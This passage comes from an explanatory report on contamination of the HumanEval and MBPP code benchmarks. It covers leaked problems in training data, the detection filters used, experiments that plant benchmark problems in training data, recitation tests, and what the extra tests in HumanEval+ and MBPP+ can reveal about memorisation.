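| Embedding search (Multi-QA BERT) | 0.985 | 0.938 | 0.774 | 0.788 |
| Language model as judge | 1 | 0.995 | 0.974 | 0.980 |

The judge's 0.995 on rephrased Python corresponds to one mistake in 200 pairs. The n-gram filter found none of the 100 rephrased problems.

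Yang and colleagues checked each rephrased problem with a detector such as n-gram overlap, and had the model try again if the detector caught it. The rephrased problems were therefore selected to get past this kind of filter, which makes the zero less surprising. The result shows that rewording can defeat an n-gram filter completely, but it isn't an estimate of how many naturally reworded copies get through.

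The judge's score may also overstate its accuracy, because random pairs are easy to tell apart, while a real dataset contains many exercises that are similar to a HumanEval problem without being the same. NVIDIA's developers ran a harder test in 2026, with more than 10,000 altered versions of questions from two other benchmarks and a similar number of unrelated questions from the same fields. Their judge detected 87.5% of the altered questions from Terminal-Bench, which has command-line tasks, and 79.1% from GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions. It wrongly flagged only one unrelated question.

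Yang and colleagues then ran their judge on real training datasets and counted the HumanEval problems that had a rephrased version in each. These counts also date from 2023:

| Training data | HumanEval problems found | Share of 164 |
|---|---|---|
| The Stack (4 GB subset) | 31 | 18.9% |
| StarCoder-Data (2.4 GB subset) | 26 | 15.9% |
| CodeExercise-Python | 26 | 15.9% |
| CodeAlpaca | 21 | 12.8% |
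| RedPajama (16 GB subset) | 14 | 8.5% |
| Evol-Instruct-Code | 13 | 7.9% |
| Rosetta Code | 4 | 2.4% |

The contamination figures for The Stack, StarCoder-Data and RedPajama are probably underestimates, since Yang and colleagues searched only a sample. For The Stack, they searched 4 gigabytes, roughly a thousandth of the first version's total of about 3.1 terabytes.

Some of the matches are ordinary exercises. In RedPajama, the judge matched HumanEval's `change_base`, which converts a number to a base below 10, with a recursive function that handles bases up to 16. Programmers have been writing functions like this for decades, and nothing suggests that whoever wrote this one knew HumanEval. A model trained on it has still been exposed to a solution, so the counts are reasonable estimates of exposure, but they don't measure how often people or models copied the benchmark.

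The choice of filter can change the answer enormously. The developers of a model for computer security published the results of four checks for HumanEval problems in their training datasets, in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025). These are the shares of HumanEval that each check flagged in the three datasets with any matches:

| Check | One dataset | Another | Another |
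|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Shared run of 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Embedding search | 58.5% | 71.3% | 30.5% |
| Embedding search with a language model | 12.8% | 3.0% | 4.9% |

A developer would report no contamination using only the n-gram check, but would report that most of HumanEval had leaked into two of the datasets using only the embedding search. The language model's figures are the most believable, but they include any common exercises it misclassified as HumanEval problems.

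### What developers filtered in 2025 and 2026

N-gram matching remains the standard way to find benchmark problems in training data, according to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025), even though it misses problems reworded with synonyms. *Seed-Coder* (2025) reports removing all data that shared a run of ten words with HumanEval, MBPP or any of several other benchmarks. This was done for both pretraining, the long first stage on general text and code, and post-training, the later stages that turn the model into an assistant.

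Other developers filter only part of the data. *CWM* (2025) describes checking the prompts for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) against HumanEval and MBPP using MinHash, which estimates from short fingerprints how much text two documents share. For *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI concentrated its filtering on mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, because earlier research suggested that models memorise most near the end of training. This is sensible, but copies of HumanEval may well have stayed in the pretraining data.

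Most developers who discuss reworded problems admit that their filters would miss them. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026), a study of synthetic textbooks, flagged any document that shared even one 13-gram with a benchmark, but still warns that this does not rule out paraphrases. The K2-Horizon developers give the same warning about paraphrases and translations. *State-of-the-art Small Language Coder Model* (2025), however, reports that its n-gram filter also catches rewritten problems and has perfect recall. Yang and colleagues' results make this hard to believe for anything beyond light rewriting.

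The audit of model dependencies found that NVIDIA used an embedding model to remove training samples similar to problems in HumanEval, MBPP and two other code benchmarks. For Nemotron 3.5, NVIDIA used n-grams, embeddings and a judge to remove 20,671 post-training samples, about 0.09% of the total. These samples matched 6% of the questions in the 30 benchmarks it checked.

Developers sometimes check code for contamination less carefully than other subjects. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a test of its fine-tuning data against every benchmark it reports. The developers looked for about 20 eight-word phrases from each benchmark problem and dropped any training sample that contained at least half of them. They also ran an embedding search and checked the closest matches by hand, but only for mathematics and science questions, which they considered most likely to leak.

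The K2-Horizon developers published the most detailed counts. They compared their data with 208 benchmarks and removed matches for the 18 whose scores they report. For HumanEval+ they found 353 matches in 341 documents, or about one per document. For MBPP+ they found 137 matches in 24 documents, or nearly six per document, as one would expect if those documents contained pieces of the benchmark file.

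The HumanEval+ number is surprisingly low, given that GitHub alone had thousands of copies of HumanEval prompts in 2024. Perhaps the makers of the public code collections that K2-Horizon draws on had already removed most of them. The filter also counted a document as a match only if it scored at least 0.85 for overlap with a problem, and most of the matches it removed, across all benchmarks, were nearly exact copies.

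## Whether seeing a solution in training raises the score

Riddell and colleagues found that language models solve far more of the HumanEval and MBPP problems whose solutions are in their training data than of the other problems. Having seen the solutions probably explains part of this difference, but programs that many people have already written also tend to be easy. Later researchers planted the problems in training data themselves so that they could choose which ones a model had seen.

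### How to find a solution in the training data

Riddell and colleagues needed models with public training data. They chose StarCoderBase, trained on The Stack, and two families of models, Pythia and CodeGen-NL, trained on the Pile, an older public collection of text and code. They searched 60 GB of Python code from The Stack and the 95 GB of the Pile that came from GitHub. For each problem, the search had four steps:

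1. Slide a window the length of the canonical solution along the training data, one character at a time. At each position, count the edits needed to turn the text in the window into the solution, and convert the count into a similarity from 0 to 100.
2. Keep the 500 most similar passages.
3. Compare each of these with the canonical solution using Dolos, a plagiarism detector for programming courses. Dolos turns a program into a syntax tree, which records its structure but not its names or layout, and measures how many short pieces two trees share.
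4. Take the higher of the two similarities for each passage. The problem's similarity is that of its best match.

Text and structural comparisons each catch copies that the other misses. The commented-out program for sums of square numbers had a text similarity of 91 but a structural similarity of 0, because comments aren't part of the tree. The graph function that matched the test for distinct numbers had a text similarity of 79 and a structural similarity of 93.

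A problem counted as seen if its best match had a similarity of 100. The table shows how many problems met this standard. The Stack has many matches even though its makers had filtered it to remove both benchmarks.

| Training data | HumanEval (164 problems) | MBPP (500 test problems) |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 20 (12.2%) | 18 (3.6%) |
| The Stack | 31 (18.9%) | 104 (20.8%) |

### Scores on seen and unseen problems

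The largest StarCoderBase model, with 15.5 billion parameters, solved 74 of the 104 seen MBPP problems (71.2%) and 134 of the other 396 (33.8%). Its overall score was 208 of 500 (41.6%).

If the two groups were equally hard, the model would have solved about 33.8% of the 104 problems without the exact matches, or 35 instead of 74. Its overall score would also have been 33.8%, so the exact matches would account for about 8 points. The true figure is smaller if the seen problems were easier than the others and larger if they were harder.

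Riddell and colleagues also report scores after removing problems with near matches. From these we can work out how the same model did at each level of similarity:

| Similarity of best match in The Stack | MBPP problems | Solved | HumanEval problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 104 | 71% | 31 | 65% |
| Above 90, below 100 | 57 | 42% | 34 | 44% |
| Above 80, up to 90 | 93 | 40% | 39 | 8% |
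| 80 or below | 246 | 30% | 60 | 20% |

On MBPP, the model did better the closer the match. If it had solved only 30% of all MBPP problems, the rate in the bottom row, it would have lost about 12 points rather than 8. HumanEval fits this pattern less well, because the model did worse on problems with fairly close matches than on those with no close match. These groups contain only 39 and 60 problems, so other differences between the problems could easily outweigh the effect of exposure.

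Riddell and colleagues suggest that contamination may explain much of the difference between models. StarCoderBase led the largest Pythia model by 23.8 points on MBPP, and by 13.9 points after they removed the problems with a similarity above 80 to each model's own training data. But this removed 254 problems for StarCoderBase and 57 for Pythia, so the second comparison uses two different sets of problems.

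### Whether the seen problems were easier

*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on generated code, repeats the finding that models score higher on problems that overlap with their training data. The finding is correct, but it doesn't explain why they score higher. Riddell and colleagues tried to rule out easier problems as the cause by testing CodeGen-NL, which had not trained on The Stack. If the 104 overlapping problems were easy, CodeGen-NL should also have done well on them.

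The 16-billion-parameter version solved 11.5% of the 104 seen problems and 21.7% of the rest. Taken at face value, this means the seen problems were no easier than the rest and may have been harder, in which case the 8 points would underestimate the effect of seeing a solution.

However, the counts behind this control are inconsistent. In Riddell and colleagues' table, only two of the 18 MBPP problems with matches in the Pile also had matches in The Stack. But their appendix lists three problems with at least ten exact matches in each collection (finding the closest smaller number, counting the true values in a list, and finding the smallest number in a list), so the overlap must be at least three.

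Two is also surprisingly few, because many of the matches are one-line programs that any large collection of code should contain, and we'd expect about four of the 104 even among 18 problems picked at random. Perhaps the researchers' files for the two collections numbered the MBPP problems differently. In that case, CodeGen-NL's 11.5% comes from a more or less arbitrary group of problems, and the control can't rule out that the seen problems were easier.

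The same control gives the opposite result on HumanEval. CodeGen-NL solved 15 of the 31 problems with matches in The Stack (48.4%) and 9 of the other 133 (6.8%). One reason is that 16 of the 20 Pile matches were also Stack matches, so CodeGen-NL's own training data contained about half of the 31 solutions.

We can partly correct for this by setting aside the 20 problems with matches in the Pile, CodeGen-NL's training data. CodeGen-NL solved 12 of them. All but four of the 20 also had matches in The Stack, so at least eight of the 12 did. CodeGen-NL therefore solved between three and seven of the 15 problems that matched only The Stack, and between five and nine of the 129 that matched neither collection. That is 20–47% of the Stack-only problems but just 4–7% of the unmatched ones, although the search had found no solutions to either group in its training data.

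The most likely explanation is that the matched HumanEval problems were easier, such as adding two numbers or returning the length of a string. The Pile search may also have missed some solutions, because it covered only the code from GitHub. The calculation used for MBPP also gives an effect of about 8 points for StarCoderBase on HumanEval, but the true effect of the exact matches is probably smaller.

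### False matches and forgotten solutions

Some of the problems that Riddell and colleagues counted as seen had no real match. One MBPP task is to count the positive numbers in a list, and its canonical solution adds one to a counter whenever `num >= 0`. The search matched it with a function that adds one whenever `v <= 0`. Dolos gave the pair a similarity of 100 because the two programs have the same structure. The search also matched a program that finds the last digit of a number, `n % 10`, with one that returns `b << 1`, which doubles a number.

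This happened more often on HumanEval. The appendix lists 18 problems with at least ten exact matches in The Stack and gives an example match for each. Only about six of the examples do the same job as the canonical solution, though some of the printed code is cut off. For a problem about an invented number sequence, the example is a program that records which items in a list are even. The 18.9% figure for HumanEval therefore probably overcounts copied canonical solutions.

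The count may still understate exposure, because the search looked for only one solution to each problem and a model may have seen another. False matches usually make the effect of exposure look smaller, since they put unseen problems in the seen group. But they are most likely for problems with short, simple solutions, which tend to be easy, so they could also make the effect look larger.

Models also fail on problems whose solutions appear many times in their training data. One MBPP task is to add up n, n − 2, n − 4 and so on. The Stack contains the canonical solution at least ten times, once under the same function name, but StarCoderBase wrote a program that adds up every whole number below n. It also failed to find the closest number smaller than n, where the canonical solution is `n - 1`. The matching functions in The Stack had names such as `percentage`, which would hardly help a model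 connect the code with the task.

### Code with and without its description

A benchmark gives a model a description and asks for the matching code, so it may matter whether the model saw the two together in training. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Means Overestimation?*, tested this with StarCoder and LLaMA. For each test they took 100 functions from a model's training data. In some tests the training data had a description directly above each function. In others it had only the code, and the researchers wrote the descriptions. For comparison, they changed the names in the code and description to make versions the models hadn't seen.

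When the models had seen the description and code together, they scored 5.6% to 21.8% higher, in relative terms, on the original functions than on the renamed ones. When they had seen only the code, they showed no significant gain, and StarCoder scored lower on the original Java functions than on the renamed ones. This would help explain StarCoderBase's failures, since Riddell and colleagues looked for code without checking whether a description came with it.

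But these scores measure how closely a program resembles the original, not whether it works. Renaming also leaves the algorithm unchanged, so the models had seen the logic of both versions. The experiment can detect a model repeating the exact text of a solution, but it can't show whether seeing the bare code helps a model pass the tests.

### Planting the problems on purpose

Researchers can test whether seeing a solution raises the score by training a model on a random half of a benchmark, since the two halves should be about equally hard. *Dynamic Benchmarking of Reasoning Capabilities in Code Large Language Models* (2025) reports that pass@1 on a code benchmark rose steadily as more of it leaked into the fine-tuning data, while scores on other benchmarks hardly changed.

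Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, ran this kind of experiment on MBPP with the open 7-billion-parameter model Olmo 3. They trained one version on exact copies of half the problems, and another on newly written equivalents of the same half, which look different but need the same method. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked answers, so the exact copies didn't necessarily come with MBPP's canonical solutions. They trained a third version on text from Olmo's own training data that resembled MBPP problems but wasn't equivalent to any of them.

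| Extra training | MBPP half used in training | Other half of MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Equivalent problems | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| Similar text, different problems | – | 48.8% | 53.1% |

Each MBPP score has a standard error of a little over three points. Training on exact copies of MBPP problems raised the score by about 17 points on those problems and only 2 on the others, so most of the gain came from having seen those particular problems. Training on equivalent problems raised the score by about 9 points on one half of MBPP, 7 on the other, and nearly 12 on HumanEval. In that case the model seems to have become better at short Python exercises in general, with little sign that it remembered particular answers.

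Seeing a solution in training can raise a model's score in two ways. The model may memorise the solution to a test problem, or it may learn how to solve problems of that type. The second is mostly ordinary learning, but the score will exaggerate the model's general ability if the training data contain unusually many problems of the benchmark's type.

Spiesberger and colleagues also searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data for problems equivalent to MBPP's, and found at least one for every test problem. Equivalent problems can have differently written solutions. To flatten a nested list, for example, MBPP's program keeps a stack of unfinished lists, while the program in the training data calls itself on each inner list. Every MBPP problem may therefore have appeared in some form in the training data of modern models. In the StarCoderBase comparison, calling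 396 problems "unseen" meant only that the search had found no identical program.

### How the effect fades with more training

A few copies of HumanEval among trillions of tokens are a much weaker exposure than training on half the benchmark just before the test. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models, of 34 to 344 million parameters, on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. With ten copies or fewer, the models did about as well as uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to the ceiling.

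For the largest of these models, 100 copies of the MATH test set made up about 2% of the training data. HumanEval's share of a modern training set is far smaller. At 300 tokens per problem, the 99 copies suggested by Matton and colleagues' GitHub search come to about 5 million tokens, or 0.00002% of K2-Horizon's 22 trillion. However, the larger models gained more from the same number of copies, and commercial models are at least a thousand times larger, so the 100-copy threshold probably doesn't apply to them.

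Schaeffer and colleagues then continued training the models on fresh text for up to 16 times as long. Uncontaminated models became better at predicting the test solutions, while heavily contaminated ones became worse as the copies made up a shrinking share of their training data. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports similar fading for answers planted from seven benchmarks. The effect of 144 repetitions was still statistically significant after further training on five times the amount of text usually recommended for a model of that size.

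The advantage from seeing leaked problems can also disappear and later return. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on leaked school mathematics problems early in a training run. Its advantage over a clean model peaked, disappeared, and then returned after post-training, so the model had kept something from the leaked problems even while its scores were no higher than the clean model's.

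Yang, Lin and colleagues found the reverse with GPT-2, a small older model that they trained from scratch. Planted description–code pairs improved its results when they tested it directly or after fine-tuning on 500 examples, but not after fine-tuning on up to 100,000 other examples. The amount of post-training therefore seems to matter, as well as how closely it resembles the test.

Fading may protect code benchmarks less than this suggests, because their solutions are short. When Schaeffer and colleagues raised a heavily contaminated model's temperature from 0 to 1, making its word choices more random, its accuracy fell by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens. HumanEval's canonical solutions average 54 tokens, and researchers often test at temperature 0.

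The number of copies also grows with the size of the training data. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) found more contaminated test questions for most benchmarks in DCLM-baseline, a large public text collection from 2022, than in the older Pile, and 17 times as many for ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. A single unfiltered web crawl from January 2025 had fewer than DCLM-baseline, so newer data isn't always more contaminated.

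### Models that recite HumanEval

Some recent models can certainly still reproduce parts of the benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a test of four open base models. The researchers gave each model three worked examples and a HumanEval problem, and let it keep writing after its answer. Another problem counted as recited only if the model wrote out its whole prompt and canonical solution, apart from differences in capitals and spacing. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash answered the question and then wrote the next four problems in the benchmark's order, including the misspelling "examble".

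| Base model | HumanEval recited | HumanEval solved | Solved if recited problems count as wrong | MBPP recited | MBPP solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 100% | 3.7% | 9.2% | 92.6% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 98.8% | 25.8% | 0.4% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 76.4% | 67.8% | 0% | 72.2% |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 88.7% | 82.6% | 0% | 75.4% |

Recitation is much stronger evidence of memorisation than a search of the training data, because it shows that the models can still reproduce the solutions. A high score doesn't require recitation, as Hy3-preview solved 88.7% of HumanEval while reciting 6.7% of it. But a low recitation rate doesn't prove that a model never saw the benchmark. Hy3-preview wrote out the full prompts of 18.9% of the problems, usually followed by a different solution from the benchmark's.

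The researchers propose marking every recited problem wrong, which lowers ERNIE's score from 100% to 3.7%. This is a very pessimistic lower bound on its score without memory, because it assumes that ERNIE would fail every problem it can recite. Comparing ERNIE with the other models suggests a more realistic figure. If it would have done about as well as DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Hy3-preview without the leaked solutions, memory added between 11 and 24 points. ERNIE may be the stronger model, in which case memory added less. It also had the highest score of the four on a 500-problem subset of MATH, where none of them recited any problem with its answer.

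## What HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add, and what extra tests can show about memory

HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are versions of HumanEval and MBPP with many more tests for each problem. Liu and colleagues published HumanEval+ in 2023 as a stricter check on whether programs are correct, and nearly every model scores lower on it than on HumanEval. The drop is mostly due to wrong programs that passed the old tests. Some researchers describe the extra tests as a defence against memorisation, but a correct solution passes them whether the model worked it out or remembered it. The main exception is a small group of HumanEval problems whose published solutions are wrong, where a memorised solution can fail the extra tests.

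### How EvalPlus makes new tests

Liu and colleagues wrote a program called EvalPlus to generate the tests. It handles each problem in four steps:

1. It sends ChatGPT the reference solution, a few existing test inputs and a request for more interesting ones. Three such requests give about 30 new inputs, called seeds.
2. It picks a seed at random and changes it slightly, in a way that suits its data type. This is type-aware mutation. A whole number goes up or down by one, a piece of text loses or repeats a fragment, and a list loses, repeats or gains an item. The changed input joins the seeds, and EvalPlus repeats the process for up to an hour to make about 1,000 more inputs.
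3. It throws out inputs that break the problem's input contract, a line of code such as `assert n > 0` that states which inputs the function has to handle. Liu and colleagues wrote contracts by hand for 83 of the 164 problems.
4. It runs the model's program and the reference solution on the remaining inputs and compares the results. The model's program has to match every time. For each input it may take up to four times as long as the reference solution, or 200 milliseconds if that is longer.

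ChatGPT helps with the first step because some functions need inputs with a particular structure. If a function expects a palindrome (a word that reads the same in both directions), random changes will rarely produce one. Mutation supplies most of the inputs because it is much faster and cheaper.

For the greatest common divisor, mutation might turn the input (144, 60) into (143, 60). The reference solution computes the right answer, 1, so nobody has to work it out by hand. The method therefore depends on correct reference solutions. Liu and colleagues rewrote all 164 and compared them with HumanEval's originals, 18 of which (11%) turned out to have defects: ten had faulty logic, five mishandled cases such as an empty list, and three were very slow.

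HumanEval+ has 764.1 tests per problem on average, compared with 9.6 in HumanEval. The usual figure for HumanEval is 7.7. Liu and colleagues get 9.6 because they count each input as a test, and four problems check the program on about a hundred random inputs.

Most of the new tests are redundant. Liu and colleagues also made a smaller set with 16.1 tests per problem, and GPT-4 scored 78.0% on it, close to its 76.2% on the full set and well below its 88.4% on HumanEval. The smaller set combines tests that together run every branch of the reference solution, tests that detect small bugs planted on purpose, and tests that had caught wrong programs written by other models. GPT-4 scored 78.7% with the tests that had caught other models and 86.0% with the tests that cover every branch. Different models therefore tend to fail on the same inputs, perhaps because they learned from the same code or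 because the problems invite the same mistakes.

### Problem 58, where a wrong program passes

ChatGPT's wrong answer to HumanEval problem 58, on the sorted common elements of two lists, got past HumanEval's tests. This short program makes the same mistake:

```python
def common(l1: list, l2: list):
    shared = sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
    return list(set(shared))
```

The first line finds the shared elements and sorts them correctly. The second line removes repeats, although none remain, and can undo the sorting in the process. The table shows what the program returns for three HumanEval inputs and one that EvalPlus added.

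| Source of the input | First list | Second list | Right answer | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | [4, 3, 2, 8] | [] | [] | [] |
| HumanEval | [5, 3, 2, 8] | [3, 2] | [2, 3] | [2, 3] |
| HumanEval | [4, 3, 2, 8] | [3, 2, 4] | [2, 3, 4] | [2, 3, 4] |
| HumanEval+ | [6, 8, 1] | [6, 8, 1] | [1, 6, 8] | [8, 1, 6] |

The program gets the first three right by luck. In the standard version of Python, a small set has eight slots, and a whole number goes into the slot given by its remainder after division by eight. The numbers 2, 3 and 4 go into slots 2, 3 and 4, so they come out in order. The number 8 has a remainder of 0, so it goes into the first slot and comes out before 1 and 6. All three HumanEval inputs have an 8 in the first list but not in the second, so 8 is never a shared element.

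HumanEval's published solution to problem 58 sorts as its last step and is correct. ChatGPT therefore didn't copy this mistake from the benchmark.

### How far the scores fell

Liu and colleagues tested 26 models from 2021 to 2023. Each model wrote one program per problem at temperature zero, and most also wrote 200 per problem at each of several higher temperatures. Almost all the scores fell. The largest falls were 23.1% at temperature zero and, at the higher temperatures, 19.3% for pass@1, 24.9% for pass@10 and 28.9% for pass@100. These percentages are relative to each model's earlier score, so they are larger than the falls in percentage points.

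Here are the temperature-zero results for six of the models:

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | Problems lost | Share of earlier passes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | 20 | 14% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 16 | 13% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama 34B | 73.2% | 64.6% | 14 | 12% |
| Phind-CodeLlama 34B | 71.3% | 67.1% | 7 | 6% |
| StarCoder 15B | 34.1% | 29.3% | 8 | 14% |
| InCoder 6.7B | 15.9% | 12.2% | 6 | 23% |

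InCoder's 23% is the largest relative fall at temperature zero, but it comes from only six problems. GPT-4 lost the most problems. The largest fall of all was in pass@100, which is natural because a model with a hundred attempts at a problem needs only one program to pass the tests, and weak tests make that much easier.

The extra tests also changed some rankings. WizardCoder and Phind were no better than ChatGPT on HumanEval but beat it on HumanEval+. Liu and colleagues treat this as evidence that weak tests can rank models wrongly. That may be true in general, but this example is less convincing because WizardCoder leads ChatGPT by only two problems on HumanEval+. When they sampled 200 programs per problem instead, ChatGPT's pass@1 was about eight points higher than WizardCoder's on both benchmarks, and Phind's was higher than ChatGPT's on both.

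### Why the drop doesn't measure recall

The argument that extra tests can't reveal memorisation has three premises:

1. The task stays the same, so a solution to the old problem is also a solution to the new one.
2. A correct program passes every correct test, wherever the model got it.
3. A program that passes the old tests and fails a correct new one must therefore be wrong.

The drop in score from HumanEval to HumanEval+ therefore comes from wrong programs that the original tests accepted. Correct memorised solutions pass both sets of tests, so they do not contribute to the drop.

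In fact, memorising correct solutions makes the fall smaller. Suppose that *r* is the share of a model's passes on the old tests that are correct memorised solutions, and *e* is the share of its other passes that are really wrong. Then

$$\text{share of passes lost} = (1 - r) \times e$$

Suppose a model passes 131 of the 164 HumanEval problems, and a tenth of the passing programs it worked out for itself contain a mistake that only the HumanEval+ tests catch. If it worked out all 131, it would lose about 13 of them on HumanEval+ and score 72%. If it recalled 50 correct solutions and worked out the other 81, it would lose about 8 and score 75%. Relying more on memory would therefore give it a higher HumanEval+ score and a smaller drop from HumanEval.

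Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested something close to this in *Memorize or Generalize?* (2025). They trained the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 226 MBPP+ problems with their solutions and held out another 57.

| Training | The 226 training problems | The 57 other problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | 56.1% |
| 20 passes through the data | 82.3% | 47.4% |
| 60 passes through the data | 94.2% | 45.6% |

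The score rose by almost 33 points on the training problems but fell by about 10 on the others. The model had learned those particular answers without becoming better at programming, and they passed MBPP+'s tests.

The second premise, that a correct program passes every correct test, needs two qualifications. A correct program can still fail if it is too slow. A test can also be unfair if the problem doesn't specify what should happen for its input, because the expected output is then whatever the reference solution returns.

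Suppose that mutation produced the input (3, −1) for the greatest common divisor, and no contract excluded it. HumanEval's published solution returns −1, while Python's standard library function returns 1. The test would pass a model that reproduced the published solution and fail one that sensibly called the library function. Such unfair tests favour recall, because a memorised reference solution gives the expected output even where the problem is unclear. Liu and colleagues wrote contracts to exclude such inputs, and acknowledge that vague descriptions can make capable models look incapable.

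### What MBPP+ changed

MBPP+ came later than HumanEval+ and changed the problems and reference solutions as well as the tests. According to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of evalplus*, the maintainers started from the subset of 427 problems that Google had checked by hand. They removed badly formed problems, which left 399, corrected wrong reference solutions and raised the average number of tests per problem from 3.1 to 108.5.

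In April 2024 EvalPlus's maintainers removed another 21 problems, leaving 378. According to the project page, these had wrong tests inherited from MBPP. The maintainers expected the removal to raise pass@1 by about four points on both the old and the new tests. Researchers often report differences of about that size between two models, so scores on the 399-problem and 378-problem versions aren't comparable.

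It's less clear whether MBPP+ also changed the wording. Yin, Tian and colleagues (2026) write in *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* that it fixed ambiguous descriptions. The release notes mention removing problems and correcting solutions, but no new descriptions. Yin and colleagues may mean the descriptions that Google had already rewritten for its cleaner subset. For HumanEval+, the release notes list only one prompt change, for problem 114.

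Changes in wording can affect a comparison between an MBPP+ score and a published score on the 500 original MBPP test problems, because the two scores differ in their problems and possibly their prompts, as well as their tests. When a researcher uses EvalPlus for both scores, the model writes each program once, and EvalPlus runs it first on the old tests and then on all of them. Both scores come from the same prompt, so the prompt can't cause the drop between them.

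### Where extra tests can expose recall

EvoEval changes existing problems, while EvalPlus adds tests and leaves the problems alone. Chen, Zhang and colleagues write that both aim "to reduce memorization biases" by making subtle changes to existing tasks, but this is true only of EvoEval. Their own training experiment shows how much memorised answers can raise MBPP+ scores.

Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026) claim more carefully in *daVinci-LLM* that the extra tests make it harder to get a high score through "superficial pattern matching". They are right if this means writing code that looks like a typical answer but fails on unusual inputs. A model that has partly memorised a solution might write such code, but so might a model that has never seen the problem and reasons carelessly, and the test results don't distinguish between these two cases.

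Extra tests catch hard-coded answers, like those some models wrote for MBPP after seeing its three tests in the prompt. Such code fails when the benchmark adds about a hundred tests that the prompt doesn't show. Extra tests also catch a model that has memorised a benchmark's test answers but no solution. In both cases, a lower score on the augmented benchmark reflects copying, though only of a crude kind.

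The best case for extra tests as a check on memory is a model that repeats a faulty published solution. HumanEval problem 124 asks whether a date is valid. Its published solution checks the day separately for long and short months, and it rejects a date that meets this condition:

```python
month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30
```

HumanEval's reference solution to problem 124, which validates dates, contains a check meant only for months with 30 days. The check needs brackets around `day < 1 or day > 30`. Without them, Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so the check rejects any day above 30 in any month, including valid dates such as 31 December 1999. None of HumanEval's own tests exposes the mistake, but one of the tests that EvalPlus generated does. A model that recites this solution will pass problem 124 on HumanEval and fail it on HumanEval+, and that drop would be due to memory.

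At most 18 problems are like this. A model that answered all 164 problems with the published solutions would score 100% on HumanEval and about 89% on HumanEval+, depending on whether the three slow solutions ran out of time. GPT-4 lost 20 problems, so reciting faulty published solutions can't explain its whole drop. The other five models in the table lost between 6 and 16, so their totals alone don't rule this out for them. It would still be surprising if all their losses fell on these 18 problems, because the old tests also let through mistakes on problems with correct published solutions, such as ChatGPT's on problem 58.

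A failure on problem 124 doesn't prove recall either, because forgetting brackets is a common mistake that a model could make without having seen HumanEval. A better test would be to run the model's program for each of the 18 problems on the inputs where the published solution fails, and check whether it gives the same wrong results. Running the same check on models trained before HumanEval was public would show how often such matches happen by chance. Liu and colleagues don't report results for these 18 problems separately, so their figures don show how many of the models' failures match those of the published solutions.

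ERNIE-5.5-Flash would be a good model to try this on, because it recited all but six of HumanEval's problems with their published solutions, including at least 12 of the 18 faulty ones. HumanEval+ will mark those solutions wrong if the model gives them as its answers. If it gives corrected programs instead, it either worked them out or learned them from somewhere else.

The corrected solutions may well have leaked too. The first release of EvalPlus included a file of them, and the next version removed the reference solutions from the package "to avoid data leakage". A later release put both benchmarks on Hugging Face, with HumanEval+ in HumanEval's original format, which includes a field for the reference solution. The K2-Horizon developers scanned their training data and found hundreds of matches with HumanEval+ and MBPP+. A model that reproduces a memorised corrected solution passes every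 test, so the extra tests cannot reveal the memorisation.

EvalPlus's maintainers don't present HumanEval+ and MBPP+ as protection against contamination. In the leaderboard notes, they make model providers responsible for avoiding it and warn that training on similar data can affect a model's results. They also mark the models whose training data are public, so that others can look for overlap. In *One-to-many testing for code generation from (just) natural language*, Uniyal, Singh and colleagues list two faults of MBPP: its exact phrasing is present in training data, and its tests match its instructions poorly. Adding tests can help only with the poor match between tests and instructions.

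### Errors in the new tests

HumanEval+ and MBPP+ have had errors of their own. The EvalPlus release notes list corrections by number for 19 of the 164 HumanEval+ problems, most of them to contracts or tests. The maintainers changed problem 32, which asks for a zero of a polynomial, in three releases. They first removed extreme inputs, then corrected the contract, and then corrected how EvalPlus judges answers. EvalPlus's package page records corrections to three more MBPP+ reference solutions in June 2024.

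These errors affect what a drop in score means. If a contract is missing or wrong, a correct program can fail on an input it never had to handle, and EvalPlus will count it as a wrong program that the old tests had accepted. Researchers therefore need to say which version they used. Even the leaderboard's notes give the MBPP+ version as 0.2.0, which has 378 problems, but say the benchmark has 399.

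### Scores in 2026

The strongest models have little room to improve on the original HumanEval. CodeSOTA, a site that collects benchmark results, lists scores from March and April 2026 of 97.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini, 96.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 95.1% for GPT-5. It describes the original HumanEval and MBPP as largely saturated.

Scores on the augmented versions are harder to find for leading models. In June 2026, LLM Stats listed HumanEval+ results for only ten models, averaging 72.3%. The highest was 92.9%, for Microsoft's Phi 4 Reasoning. A model that recited HumanEval's original solutions would score about 89%, so Phi 4 Reasoning must have written or learned correct programs for some of the problems whose original solutions are faulty.

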